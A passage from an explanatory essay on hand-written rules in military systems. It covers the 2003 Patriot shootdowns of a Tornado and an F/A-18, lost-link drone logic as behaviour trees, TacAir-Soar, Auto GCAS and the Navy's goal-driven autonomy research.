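| Factor | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|
| Silent transponder | A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification and the launch |
| Quick firing | If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed |
| No direct link to headquarters | With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
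| Missing Mode 1 codes | Their absence made the accident more probable |
| Broad criteria | They should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq |
| Route home | If planners had considered the Patriot positions, the aircraft might have flown a different route |

The Board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor. Here, the word means that the battery was working without its normal connection to headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. According to the published summary, the crew decided to engage and launched the missile, but the summary doesn't name the firing mode. Hawley's account suggests that many batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but that doesn't establish how this one was set.

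The US and British governments emphasised different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, which was British equipment. In Parliament, the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) said the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, but no single cause was to blame. Both explanations are accurate but partial, because the rule required both a matching flight path and no reply from the transponder. Either a narrower rule or a working transponder would have saved the aircraft.

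### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but would not fire until someone made its launchers ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier passed near Karbala, where Patriot units were expecting missiles with chemical warheads. One battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command centre. Seconds later, a second battery also reported the missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that the matching reports made everyone more confident that the missile was real.

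The officer in charge at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare for an engagement and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Because the system had a hostile track, a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, killing the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

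This was a ramification problem, but a person rather than a program missed the indirect effect. A simple program with rules about launchers, modes and tracks could have predicted that readying the launchers would fire a missile. The standby arrangement was supposed to add human judgement, but it also meant that an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to shoot.

Accounts disagree about what the radar had detected. CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, reports that Patriot misclassified the leading F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley says interference between radars created a false track, and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while looking for a missile that didn't exist. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes how both could be partly right. When several Patriot radars close together follow the same aircraft, their pulses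 can produce a false missile path, or "ghost track". If that happened here, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because both may have come from the same interference.

Nobody is likely to settle the question, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Riggs (2004), a television journalist who had travelled with the battalion, reports this in *Blue On Blue*. Riggs saw false missiles appear on the battalion's screens in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, a contractor's employee burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they told Riggs they had nearly brought down an F/A-18.

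Riggs's sources also said that on 2 April, officers at another battery about 100 miles to the south saw the second F/A-18's symbol change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" and received orders to launch. They had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White's aircraft saw fifteen ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, but if they are accurate, the same software led to very different results depending on how much time the crew had and how much they trusted it.

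### A fact that no rule used

Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked the Los Angeles Times why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all. Because the coalition controlled the sky, he said, "almost by definition any aircraft up there was either ours or British". No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The soldiers in both batteries must have known that the coalition controlled the sky, but neither Patriot's criteria nor the rules of engagement included that fact.

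This is the best evidence that missing common sense caused the shootdowns. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so a person with time to think might have looked at the symbol on the screen in Kuwait and wondered who could have launched it.

But a rule that treated every aircraft as friendly would have made no difference, because the computer had classified both tracks as missiles. To use Coyle's fact, Patriot would have had to check that classification by comparing how often a missile approaches with how often a friendly aircraft looks like one, as in the calculation above, and then reclassify the tracks as more likely to be friendly aircraft.

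Coyle's fact also isn't ordinary common-sense knowledge. It was true of one country for a few weeks and would be false in many of the wars for which the Army bought Patriot, so nobody could have put it into a general store of everyday facts years earlier. Something like John McCarthy's advice taker would have been more useful. An officer could have told it that Iraq's air force was grounded, and it would then have required more evidence before reporting an anti-radiation missile. With Patriot, somebody had to realise that the fact mattered and then change the criteria or the rules of engagement by hand.

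Coyle suggested the second of these, saying that if Patriot couldn't distinguish a missile from an aircraft, it needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. An order not to fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile without confirmation from headquarters would have protected the Tornado, even if the computer had no information about the Iraqi air force.

### Would tighter criteria have been enough?

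Hand-written rules probably did cause Patriot to shoot down the Tornado. The Board recommended limits on speed, height and descent that fitted only the missiles Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land might well have fallen outside them. Setting those limits would have changed only some numbers in the rule. It required intelligence about Iraqi weapons and someone whose job was to enter it, so the failure looks more like poor preparation than a limit of hand-written rules.

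Tighter criteria might also exclude a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. Broad criteria reduce that risk but put passing aircraft at greater risk. Patriot's criteria covered missiles from around the world, although the war was against Iraq alone. As with Cyc's microtheories, someone had to choose the right context for the rules.

For the F/A-18, the answer depends on which account is correct. If Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself, a stricter speed test could have caught the mistake. According to Riggs, an operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but the launch came too soon. If the track was a ghost, its apparent speed might have been plausible for a missile, and comparing the track with data from other sensors would have been a better safeguard. CNA notes that an E-3 radar aircraft was tracking the two F/A-18s and reporting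 them as friendly, but Patriot did not match those reports with its own tracks.

### Faults that people already knew about

Brittleness here means failure in situations that the designers didn't anticipate. The shootdowns fit this definition poorly. Ding recounts that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or covered it in training. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, Coyle's explanation was that the Pentagon saw IFF as less important than expensive, highly visible programmes. False missile tracks had also appeared at a Patriot battery in Jordan before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes,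 the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines never heard about them.

Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Officials write detailed requirements, a contractor builds to them, and soldiers try the result only when it is too late to change much. His clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia missed a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not make it a priority because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it. Talking earlier with the soldiers who used it might have corrected that belief.

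This theory explains well why known faults stayed in Patriot. It doesn't explain why the faults arose, and the Tornado was shot down partly because of a hand-written rule that could not distinguish a landing aircraft from an attacking missile. Ding acknowledges that accidents like these have several overlapping causes.

### Would people have done better?

Pilots also mistook friendly forces for enemies in the same war, despite having common sense. On 28 March, two American A-10 pilots near Basra saw orange on some vehicles and suspected that it was the marking for friendly forces. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them that no friendly forces were nearby. According to CNA, the pilots then concluded that the orange objects were rockets and attacked, killing a British soldier. A day or two after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar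 had locked on to his aircraft, apparently believing the battery was Iraqi. No soldiers were hurt.

In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they mistook it for an anti-ship cruise missile after Houthi forces in Yemen had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy. Like the Patriot crews in 2003, they were expecting missiles, which made them quick to identify the aircraft as one.

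These cases suggest that even a machine with common sense would have made mistakes without reliable information about where friendly forces were. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the Tornado, Scott McCarthy (2013) stresses that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to identify friendly aircraft and had no alternative when it failed. He argues that safety depends on how the parts of a system work together, so a battery needs a second way to recognise friendly aircraft, however good its main one is.

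The Army intended people to supply the judgement that Patriot lacked. This can work, and apparently did when officers spared the second F/A-18. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and little outside information, and its training had not covered false alarms. Hawley writes that rote drills made crews brittle in the same sense as the algorithms. If soldiers learn to fire whenever a certain symbol appears and IFF gets no reply, they are applying another hand-written rule with the same gap as the computer's.

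The case against hand-written rules is therefore stronger if it includes the drills and rules of engagement as well as the software. The case for blaming the frame problem is much weaker. Like MYCIN, Patriot's classifier doesn't predict the effects of actions, so the logical frame problem hardly arises. The relevance problem does arise, but for the officers and engineers, many of whom knew that the sky was full of friendly aircraft. They had weeks or years to think about it, and nobody used that knowledge to change the criteria.

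### What changed afterwards

The quickest change was to withdraw Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, did this after the F/A-18 was lost. Crews could then engage a target only with the Air Force's specific approval. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

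The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better sharing of radar information, and software that gives operators more control. Most of these measures improve the information that reaches the battery or give people more say over the launch, and none requires the computer to understand the war.

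The Army also accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It added checks before a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when crews faced situations they had not practised.

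## Which military machines still run on hand-written rules, and where do the rules stop fitting?

In 2026, hand-written rules still determine what many military drones do when they lose contact with their operators. The US Air Force also flies both scripted and learned software agents as it develops uncrewed wingmen for its fighters. Rules work very well for jobs such as keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground, where few facts matter and the machine can measure most of them continually. They work much worse when a good outcome depends on something the machine can't sense, such as who now holds its home airfield.

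### What is public about the current mix

The clearest surviving example is lost-link logic, the rules for what a remotely piloted aircraft does when jamming, terrain or a fault cuts its connection. Search, an Air Force test pilot who previously flew the MQ-9 drone, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that traditional aircraft then follow a fixed set of actions approved in advance, so their operators know what the machine will do by itself. Armed forces have good reason to keep the details secret, because an enemy who knew a drone's route home would know where to intercept it.

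Rules are also common in the simulators that train fighter pilots. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how developers traditionally create a simulated opponent. The developers interview experts, turn the answers into a conceptual model, and program it as a rule-based script. This takes a lot of work, and knowledge can get lost at each step. The resulting opponents are so predictable that instructors have to control many of their actions by hand.

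The mix of hand-written rules and learned software is much less clear in the U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the jet-powered drones it wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. Its announcement *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that mission software from RTX Collins has begun semi-autonomous test flights on General Atomics' YFQ-42, and that software from Shield AI has done the same on Anduril's YFQ-44. The announcement does not break down either company's software into hand-written and learned parts.

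A single percentage might not mean much, because several programs can share one flight. Aerospace America (2026) reports that in a February test, one program flew Anduril's aircraft to the test area, Shield AI's software took over for a series of exercises, and Anduril's own mission software then repeated them.

The same report contains the best public evidence that the Air Force uses both methods. Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has two XQ-58 drones that stand in for the new aircraft. Its testers began with basic navigation and safety checks, then moved to intercepting another aircraft beyond visual range. For these intercepts they used agents ranging from scripted rules of thumb to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. These tests don't establish which methods the Air Force will put into service.

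### From state machines to behaviour trees

A finite-state machine is one of the oldest ways to organise such rules. The designer lists the states the machine can be in, such as "on mission" and "returning home", and writes rules for moving between them. The machine is always in exactly one state.

A state machine gets awkward when one task interrupts another. Suppose a drone on its way home has to climb over a hill. It should then continue home, but a state called "climbing" doesn't record what the drone was doing before. The designer can split it into "climbing during the mission" and "climbing on the way home", but with four tasks and five kinds of interruption, this takes 20 combined states. Engineers call this growth a state explosion.

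A behaviour tree avoids the problem by checking its priorities again from the top, many times a second. As Gorton and colleagues recount, this method became popular in the 2000s for controlling characters in video games such as *Halo*. Each check is called a tick. It starts at the root of the tree and passes down to the branches, and every node it reaches returns one of three results: success, failure or running. Most trees use these kinds of node:

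- A condition checks a fact and returns success or failure.
- An action does something, and returns running until it has finished.
- A sequence ticks its branches in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if they all succeed.
- A fallback ticks its branches in order and stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if they all fail.

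A parallel node can also run several branches at once. Gorton and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that intercepts another by matching its speed and altitude while a separate branch steers.

Every branch returns one of the same three results, so a designer can add a branch anywhere without rewriting the rest. This makes a large tree easier to edit than a large state machine, but it doesn't help the designer notice which branches are missing.

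### The drone and the overrun airfield

Consider a made-up drone with three rules in order of priority. It must avoid the ground. If the link has been down for 30 seconds, it must fly home by a stored route and land. Otherwise, it continues its mission. As a behaviour tree, this is a fallback with three branches:

1. A sequence: the condition "ground too close", then the action "climb".
2. A sequence: the condition "link down for 30 seconds", then the action "fly the stored route home and land".
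3. The action "continue the mission".

The drone ticks this tree ten times a second. While the link works and the ground is far below, "ground too close" fails on every tick, so the first sequence fails. The fallback then tries the second sequence, which also fails because the link is up. Finally, the fallback ticks "continue the mission", which returns running.

Now the link fails. The table shows what each branch returns over the rest of the flight.

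| Time since the link failed | Ground branch | Link branch | Mission branch | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | failure | failure | running | Continues the mission |
| 30 seconds | failure | running | not ticked | Turns for home |
| 12 minutes, hill ahead | running | not ticked | not ticked | Climbs |
| 13 minutes | failure | running | not ticked | Resumes the route home |
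| 45 minutes | failure | success | not ticked | Lands |

The tree handles the hill well. The ground branch takes over for a minute, and the drone then returns to its route without needing a stored record of the interruption. The designers also made the ground check ignore the runway during an approach, because otherwise the drone could never land.

But enemy troops overran the airfield while the drone was away, and it lands intact among them. Every node did what it was written to do. The timer counted to 30, and the drone detected and cleared the hill, then followed the stored route to the right runway. An engineer testing each node would find no fault, nor would a mathematician comparing the tree with its specification.

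The mistake is an assumption of persistence that nobody wrote down, that an airfield in friendly hands at take-off will still be in friendly hands at landing. In the notation used earlier for the truck's bridge, it would be

Friendly(home, do(a, s)) ↔ Friendly(home, s).

A STRIPS planner could at least include "home airfield is friendly" in its list of facts, where somebody could delete it. The drone's behaviour tree contains no such fact. Its designers assumed the airfield would be friendly when they chose the word "home", but the drone stores only the coordinates.

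Losing the link may even be a sign that the assumption is false. If the drone's control station is at the airfield, an attack that captures the airfield will probably also cut the link, which triggers the rule and sends the drone back to the captured airfield. A pilot who suddenly couldn't reach anyone at the base would probably wonder why, and would at least look at the runway before landing.

The obvious fix is to add a condition, "home airfield is friendly", that must be true before the drone flies home. The condition is easy to write, but the drone needs a way to evaluate it while the link is down and nobody can send it news. A camera might detect vehicles beside the runway, but the drone would then have to work out whose they were. The designers could add a second airfield, but that might also have been captured. They could instead have the drone crash into the sea whenever it loses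 contact, but then it would be destroyed every time a radio failed.

Flying home may therefore be the best simple rule available. If one lost link in 1,000 coincides with the loss of the airfield, 999 drones return safely and one ends up with the enemy. Designers who had weighed those numbers would have accepted the occasional loss. The drone is brittle in the sense used here only if its designers never considered that the airfield might be lost, and the tree would look the same in either case.

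### Eight thousand rules in a simulated cockpit

TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft in training exercises, had thousands of rules, which made it harder to inspect than a system with three. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing it in 1992 with funding from DARPA. Beard, Nielsen and Kiessel report in *Self-Aware Synthetic Forces* that in 2002 it had more than 7,500 rules, grouped into about 750 operators, which are the program's individual steps and decisions. The rules covered mission planning, flight, communications, weapons and sensors.

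TacAir-Soar's greatest success came in a 1997 exercise called Synthetic Theater of War. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program flew all of the American fixed-wing aircraft in the exercise, which ran for 48 hours without a break. It could carry out most kinds of mission that the US military flies with such aircraft. This is good evidence that hand-written rules can cover a large and varied job, at least in a simulated world that the developers can study in advance.

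The following year TacAir-Soar joined exercises with people in flight simulators, which exposed more of its weaknesses. Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison report in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* that it flew more than 200 sorties in five days in July 1998. Its flying was convincing enough that one trainee, separated from his leader, mistakenly joined up with a TacAir-Soar aircraft and followed it until a controller intervened.

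The program was supposed to bomb enemy airfields and attack air defences while the trainees flew as part of the same force. In the first two days it chased fighters instead of carrying out these missions, and shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. The air defences it should have attacked could then destroy the bombers that followed. The trainees improved during the week, and by the end the program's aircraft almost always reached their targets.

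Nielsen and colleagues count this partly as a demonstration of flexibility, and each decision to fight was defensible, since an aircraft under attack has to defend itself. But together the decisions undermined the plan, and this is also the behaviour one would expect from fixed priorities that rank immediate survival above the mission.

At a demonstration later that year, TacAir-Soar flew as wingman to a person in an F-16 simulator and took spoken orders. The first human pilot used imprecise wording, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it acknowledged the call, asked him to authenticate himself with a code, and stayed on its old heading. The rules of the exercise required pilots to check unknown orders this way. A human wingman might have challenged a stranger the same way, but would more likely have recognised the leader's voice from his earlier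 orders.

### What it cost to make the rules less brittle

*Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models* (2003), by TacAir-Soar developers Nielsen, Beard and Lisse, attributes the program's brittleness to missing knowledge, particularly about what to expect, and not to the way it represents knowledge. This resembles Lenat's diagnosis, but the developers thought general common sense was far too large to write down, and they gave the program only a small amount of it, about flying. For example, if an aircraft's speed isn't zero, its position should be changing, and if it has started a turn, its heading should be changing.

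Their addition, called Recourse, compares these expectations with what is happening. For example, when an aircraft should be flying towards a patrol point, Recourse checks whether the distance is shrinking. If the aircraft hasn't arrived after an unreasonable time, Recourse treats the delay as a failure. It then tries a remedy that suits the symptom, such as turning towards the point. If that doesn't work, it tries more general remedies.

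To test this, the developers deleted rules at random and ran the same simulated missions with and without Recourse. In the first tests, in 2001, they removed about 0.1% of the rules. Without Recourse, 12.25% of the missions failed, and with it 10% did, a reduction of roughly a fifth. When they removed 1% of the rules, Recourse saved 5.25% of the missions, which they call a 6.9% improvement. If 6.9% is the share of failures that Recourse prevented, about three-quarters of the missions failed without it.

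Nearly all the remaining failures were in mission planning and communications, where Recourse had no checks yet. The developers then extended it and reported in 2003 that it recovered from every failure in the areas it covered.

These results give some support to the idea that missing everyday knowledge makes programs brittle, because a few general expectations about flight made up for many different missing rules. But the test was easier than real life, because deleting a rule removes knowledge about a world that the program's designers understood. In the case of the overrun airfield, the program still has all its rules, but the world has changed.

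Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that even with Recourse, "planes may circle endlessly waiting to land on a dead airfield". Beard and colleagues explain that the program's last resort is to land or return to its home base.

Recourse took about 100 rules. Its developers expected full coverage to need about 200, which they estimated would add only 2.5% to the cost of development. That estimate assumes these rules took no more effort to write than any others. Beard and colleagues also cite an estimate that fixing an error after delivery can cost up to 100 times as much as fixing it during development.

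New kinds of behaviour took more work to add because they interacted with the old ones. In *An Intelligent Synthetic Wingman for Army Rotary Wing Aircraft*, Jones, Wallace and Wessling (2004) describe a version the same company later built for Army helicopters. A helicopter wingman has to attack an area and stay with its leader at the same time, so whoever writes a rule for one goal has to consider the other. They warn that without a clear high-level structure, such a system can become "prohibitively expensive to maintain and adapt". XCON's engineers had the same trouble with cabinets and cables.

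Turning a pilot's knowledge into rules is slow, as it was for expert systems. In *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, van Lent and Laird tried to avoid this problem by having a program write rules from observations of an expert, in this case a small version of TacAir-Soar. The program learned nine rules for a simple patrol, eight of them reasonable. But it couldn't learn that the aircraft began its next leg whenever it came within 3,000 metres of a point. Instead, it recorded the exact distance, such as 2,987 metres, and added another with each observation.

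### Where rules are enough

The best argument for hand-written rules is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which stops fighters from flying into the ground. It repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then gives control back to the pilot. Defence Blog says it runs in the background and works even if the pilot is distracted or unconscious, though the pilot can override it.

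AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that the system had saved ten aircraft and eleven pilots since it entered service on F-16s in 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* later credited it with saving twelve F-16s and three F-22s, one of them flown by a pilot who became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. These counts leave out the times the system acted needlessly or too late. But the aircraft it saved were seconds from crashing, so a fixed rule almost certainly did something their pilots couldn't.

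Auto GCAS is essentially the first branch of the made-up drone's tree, and that branch is easier to get right than the lost-link branch. It needs few facts, mainly the height of the ground and the aircraft's position and motion, and the aircraft measures the last two many times a second. Its response, a climb, is nearly always safe, and an unnecessary climb usually does no more than annoy the pilot.

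Auto GCAS also relies on an assumption of persistence, because its map records the terrain as it was when surveyed. Mountains don't move, so the assumption is almost always true, but a mast built since the survey could make it false. The drone's stored route relies on the same kind of assumption about a wartime airfield. How long such an assumption stays reasonable depends on what it is about, as with the gun in the Yale shooting problem.

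Close-in ship defence shares most of these features. The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself in the last few seconds before impact. It mostly needs the missile's range, speed and direction, which its radar measures continuously. A person who had to approve each shot would often be too late.

The gun, however, has no response as harmless as a climb. Holding fire may let a missile hit the ship, and firing may hit friendly forces. Crews reduce this risk by keeping friendly aircraft away from the ship and by switching the gun to automatic only when they expect an attack. These precautions don't always work. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at chaff, the radar-reflecting strips that the battleship USS *Missouri* had released as a decoy, and some rounds hit the battleship.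 Patriot applied similar rules to a far larger area full of friendly aircraft, which made the same kind of mistake much more likely.

The lost-link rule does worst on every count. Whether the drone should fly home could depend on the front line, the weather, the state of the runway or a new order, and the drone can't sense most of these from the air with its link down. Flying home is a safe default only if the airfield is still safe. Engineers can reduce the risk by choosing a recovery airfield far behind the front, just as they can fence off a depot yard, but the enemy can move the front.

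### Why some engineers and commanders prefer rules

Even where a learned agent might perform better, rules are easier to supervise. According to *Search*, crews assume that rule-based software shouldn't do anything its programmers didn't explicitly provide for. Any surprise therefore indicates a fault, and the pilot can take over. When an agent looks for its own solutions, a surprise may be a mistake or a good idea, and the operator has to decide which.

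He gives an example from the first live flight of the wingman programme's shared autonomy software. The aircraft had to hold an altitude and a speed inside an area on a map, which meant working out which way to turn at the edges. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search commanded a heading that the team had planned in advance. He says an ordinary autopilot, with its pre-coded rules, would have done this task easily. The example illustrates why a test team might want rules for the simple parts of a flight, though one bad turn on a first flight isn't evidence of how the software performs now.

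Other aircraft are another reason to keep hand-written rules. At an earlier industry forum, covered in Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, Andrew van Timmeren of Anduril said that nobody wants an AI to decide on a new altitude while it is approaching an airport through controlled airspace. Set procedures keep everyone else safe because they know what to expect. He added that many testers were very uncomfortable with AI, and that the risk rating for such aircraft would stay high until there were new criteria for judging them. His company sells autonomous aircraft, so he had little reason to exaggerate the case for rules.

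Rules also make an agent's behaviour easier to trace. TacAir-Soar's developers linked its rules to the doctrine and expert interviews behind them, so a reviewer who disliked a manoeuvre could find out where it came from. Maj. Trent McMullen, who works on the XQ-58 tests at Eglin, told the 2026 forum that people will need to question AI agents after a mission as they question pilots, which is difficult with a neural network. His team makes every agent, including the most advanced learned ones, request permission before a simulated shot. Van Timmeren suggested filtering out any AI recommendation that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state. Both measures use hand-written rules to limit what a learned agent can do, and many of the rules in future wingmen may serve this purpose.

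Predictability is easy to overrate, though. A single rule is easy to predict, but TacAir-Soar's thousands of rules together still surprised the people who wrote them. Search argues that an air force unwilling to let its agents improvise should buy more remote-controlled drones or missiles instead. Predictability can also help the enemy. An opponent who learns that a drone turns for home after 30 seconds without a link can end its mission by jamming the link for that long, without having to shoot it down.

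## Can a rule-based machine notice that its plan no longer serves its orders?

The drone that flew home to a captured airfield had a rule for where to go but no record of the reason for going there. Under mission command, military commanders give human subordinates a purpose and let them choose, and if necessary change, how to achieve it. Rule-based machines can do part of this. They can detect that a plan has stopped working and switch to another goal, if somebody has described the warning signs and the alternatives. There is little evidence that they can recognise when an order has become pointless for a reason their designers never considered.

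### What mission command asks for

*Cockpit or Command Center?*, a 2024 paper from the think tank CSIS on the US Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen, describes mission command as a culture of trust that lets people at every level use disciplined initiative, guided by the commander's intent. Air Force doctrine turns this into centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Headquarters sets the aims, and the people closest to the fighting adapt to what they find. Execution is decentralised because no plan can cover everything that happens in a war and asking for permission takes time.

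Suppose a lieutenant has orders to guard a bridge so that a supply column can cross at noon. At eleven, there is no dust on the road where the column should be, and a shepherd says trucks are heading for a ford two kilometres upstream. Staying at the bridge would obey the order, but a lieutenant who understands its purpose will try to reach headquarters and, if that fails, will probably move to the ford.

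A machine in the lieutenant's place would have to detect a mismatch between the plan and the world (the empty road), explain it (the column has changed its route), and choose a new goal that serves the same purpose (guard the ford). Engineers started with detection.

### Checking what the rest of the plan needs

In the early 1970s, the Stanford researchers who had developed STRIPS gave their robot Shakey a program called PLANEX, which monitored plans as the robot carried them out. PLANEX checked only the facts that the remaining steps depended on, not everything the robot knew. Those facts can be worked out from the plan itself.

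The supply truck's plan, for example, is to load, drive to the outpost and unload. The calculation starts with the last step and works backward. Unloading delivers the stores if the truck is at the outpost with the stores aboard. Driving gets the truck to the outpost, so before the drive, the conditions for driving replace the condition that the truck be there. Loading puts the stores aboard, so they don't have to be aboard before that step.

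| Next action | What must be true for the rest of the plan to work |
|---|---|
| Load | At the depot, has fuel, bridge intact |
| Drive to the outpost | At the depot, has fuel, bridge intact, cargo aboard |
| Unload | At the outpost, cargo aboard |

After each action, the monitor looks for the lowest row whose conditions all hold and carries out that row's action. If soldiers have already loaded the truck, it skips the loading. If the cargo falls off in the depot yard, the top row still holds, so the truck loads again. If a scout reports that the bridge is down while the truck is at the depot, no row holds, so the program gives the planner the current facts and the original goal, and the planner may find a longer road.

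This is an elegant answer to part of the relevance problem, because the plan determines which facts to watch. The monitor does not check the escort or the radio link, since no step depends on them. Any gap in the descriptions of the actions, such as the missing road beyond the river, is also a gap in the monitoring.

Now suppose the outpost's garrison moved to another hill overnight. The truck has fuel, the bridge is intact and the cargo is aboard, so every check succeeds and the truck unloads its stores at an empty outpost. Replanning wouldn't help, because it would only find another way to the same place. The monitor only checks whether the plan will reach its goal. It can't judge whether the goal is still worth reaching, as the lieutenant at the bridge had to.

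### Goal-driven autonomy

In the late 2000s, researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) began working on programs that could change their own goals. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains that such programs are meant for situations in which the operator is sometimes out of reach and nobody can list the right goal for every situation in advance. The laboratory's basic method, goal-driven autonomy, adds several steps to an ordinary planner:

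1. *Expectation.* The planner produces a list of actions and, for each one, a prediction of what should be true afterwards.
2. *Discrepancy detection.* After each action, the program compares the prediction with what its sensors report.
3. *Explanation.* If they differ, it looks for a cause, such as an event it did not observe or a false assumption about the starting situation.
4. *Goal formulation.* It uses the discrepancy and its explanation to propose a new goal.
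5. *Goal management.* It adds the new goal to those it already has, picks one and sends it to the planner.

NRL tried this on a small underwater vehicle whose main job was to survey an area, for example to search for mines. The plan predicted no other vessels. When the sonar data included engine noise, the program registered a discrepancy and inferred that a vessel was within range. No rule called for a new goal, so the survey continued. When the data also included active sonar pings, the program inferred that the vessel was hostile, and a rule proposed a high-priority goal of retreating to a safe point. Once the pings stopped, the program concluded that the hostile vessel had left, and it resumed the survey.

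The vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in Chesapeake Bay. This is good evidence that the method can run on a cheap vehicle's single processor and tolerate real navigation errors in calm water. But even in the bay the other vessel was simulated, and it was unexpected only in that it wasn't in the plan. The designers had already defined what a ping meant and how to respond to one.

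It is hard to choose which predictions the program should check. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, note that unexpected events can invalidate an agent's goals as well as its plans. If the truck's program checks only the effects of its latest action, it won't notice that the cargo fell off during the drive. If it checks every fact it predicted, it may stop to explain an irrelevant change in the escort. Predicting exact values also causes false alarms, so the NRL vehicle's planner predicted a range of acceptable values for quantities such as its position.

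DiscoverHistory, an NRL method developed by Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, looks for a history of events that would account for what the agent observes. If the truck finds the bridge gone, such a program could infer an earlier flood and expect other low-lying roads to be under water, which is more useful than just recording that the bridge is missing. But it can only combine events in its model of the world. If the model contains floods but not sabotage, the program will treat a blown-up bridge as evidence of a flood. Aha reports later work in which a program revises its models and uses them to interpret similar events. This loosens the limit, but the program still needs a model to start from.

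### The ARTUE experiments

NRL's first program of this kind was ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events). *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) reports tests of ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator the Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the three scenarios, in which ARTUE commanded a Navy ship.

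| Scenario | Original goal | What happens | Goals that become appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Identify nearby ships | A submarine attacks | Identify and destroy the submarine |
| Iceberg | Carry cargo between points | Lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm begins | Take shelter, rescue people from a sinking ship |
| SubHunt | Find and destroy a submarine | The submarine lays mines | Sweep the mines |

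Paredes and Ruml (2017), in *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, report that planning with a goal reasoner beat both a program that planned once and never revised its plan and one that replanned but kept the original goal, in the Navy simulator and in a commercial-style strategy game. Molineaux and colleagues also found that each of ARTUE's components contributed to its performance.

ARTUE's win is unsurprising, because a program whose only goal is to deliver cargo will not plan to rescue anyone, however often it replans. The experiments show that being able to change goals helps when the goals need changing and the program has suitable rules for doing so.

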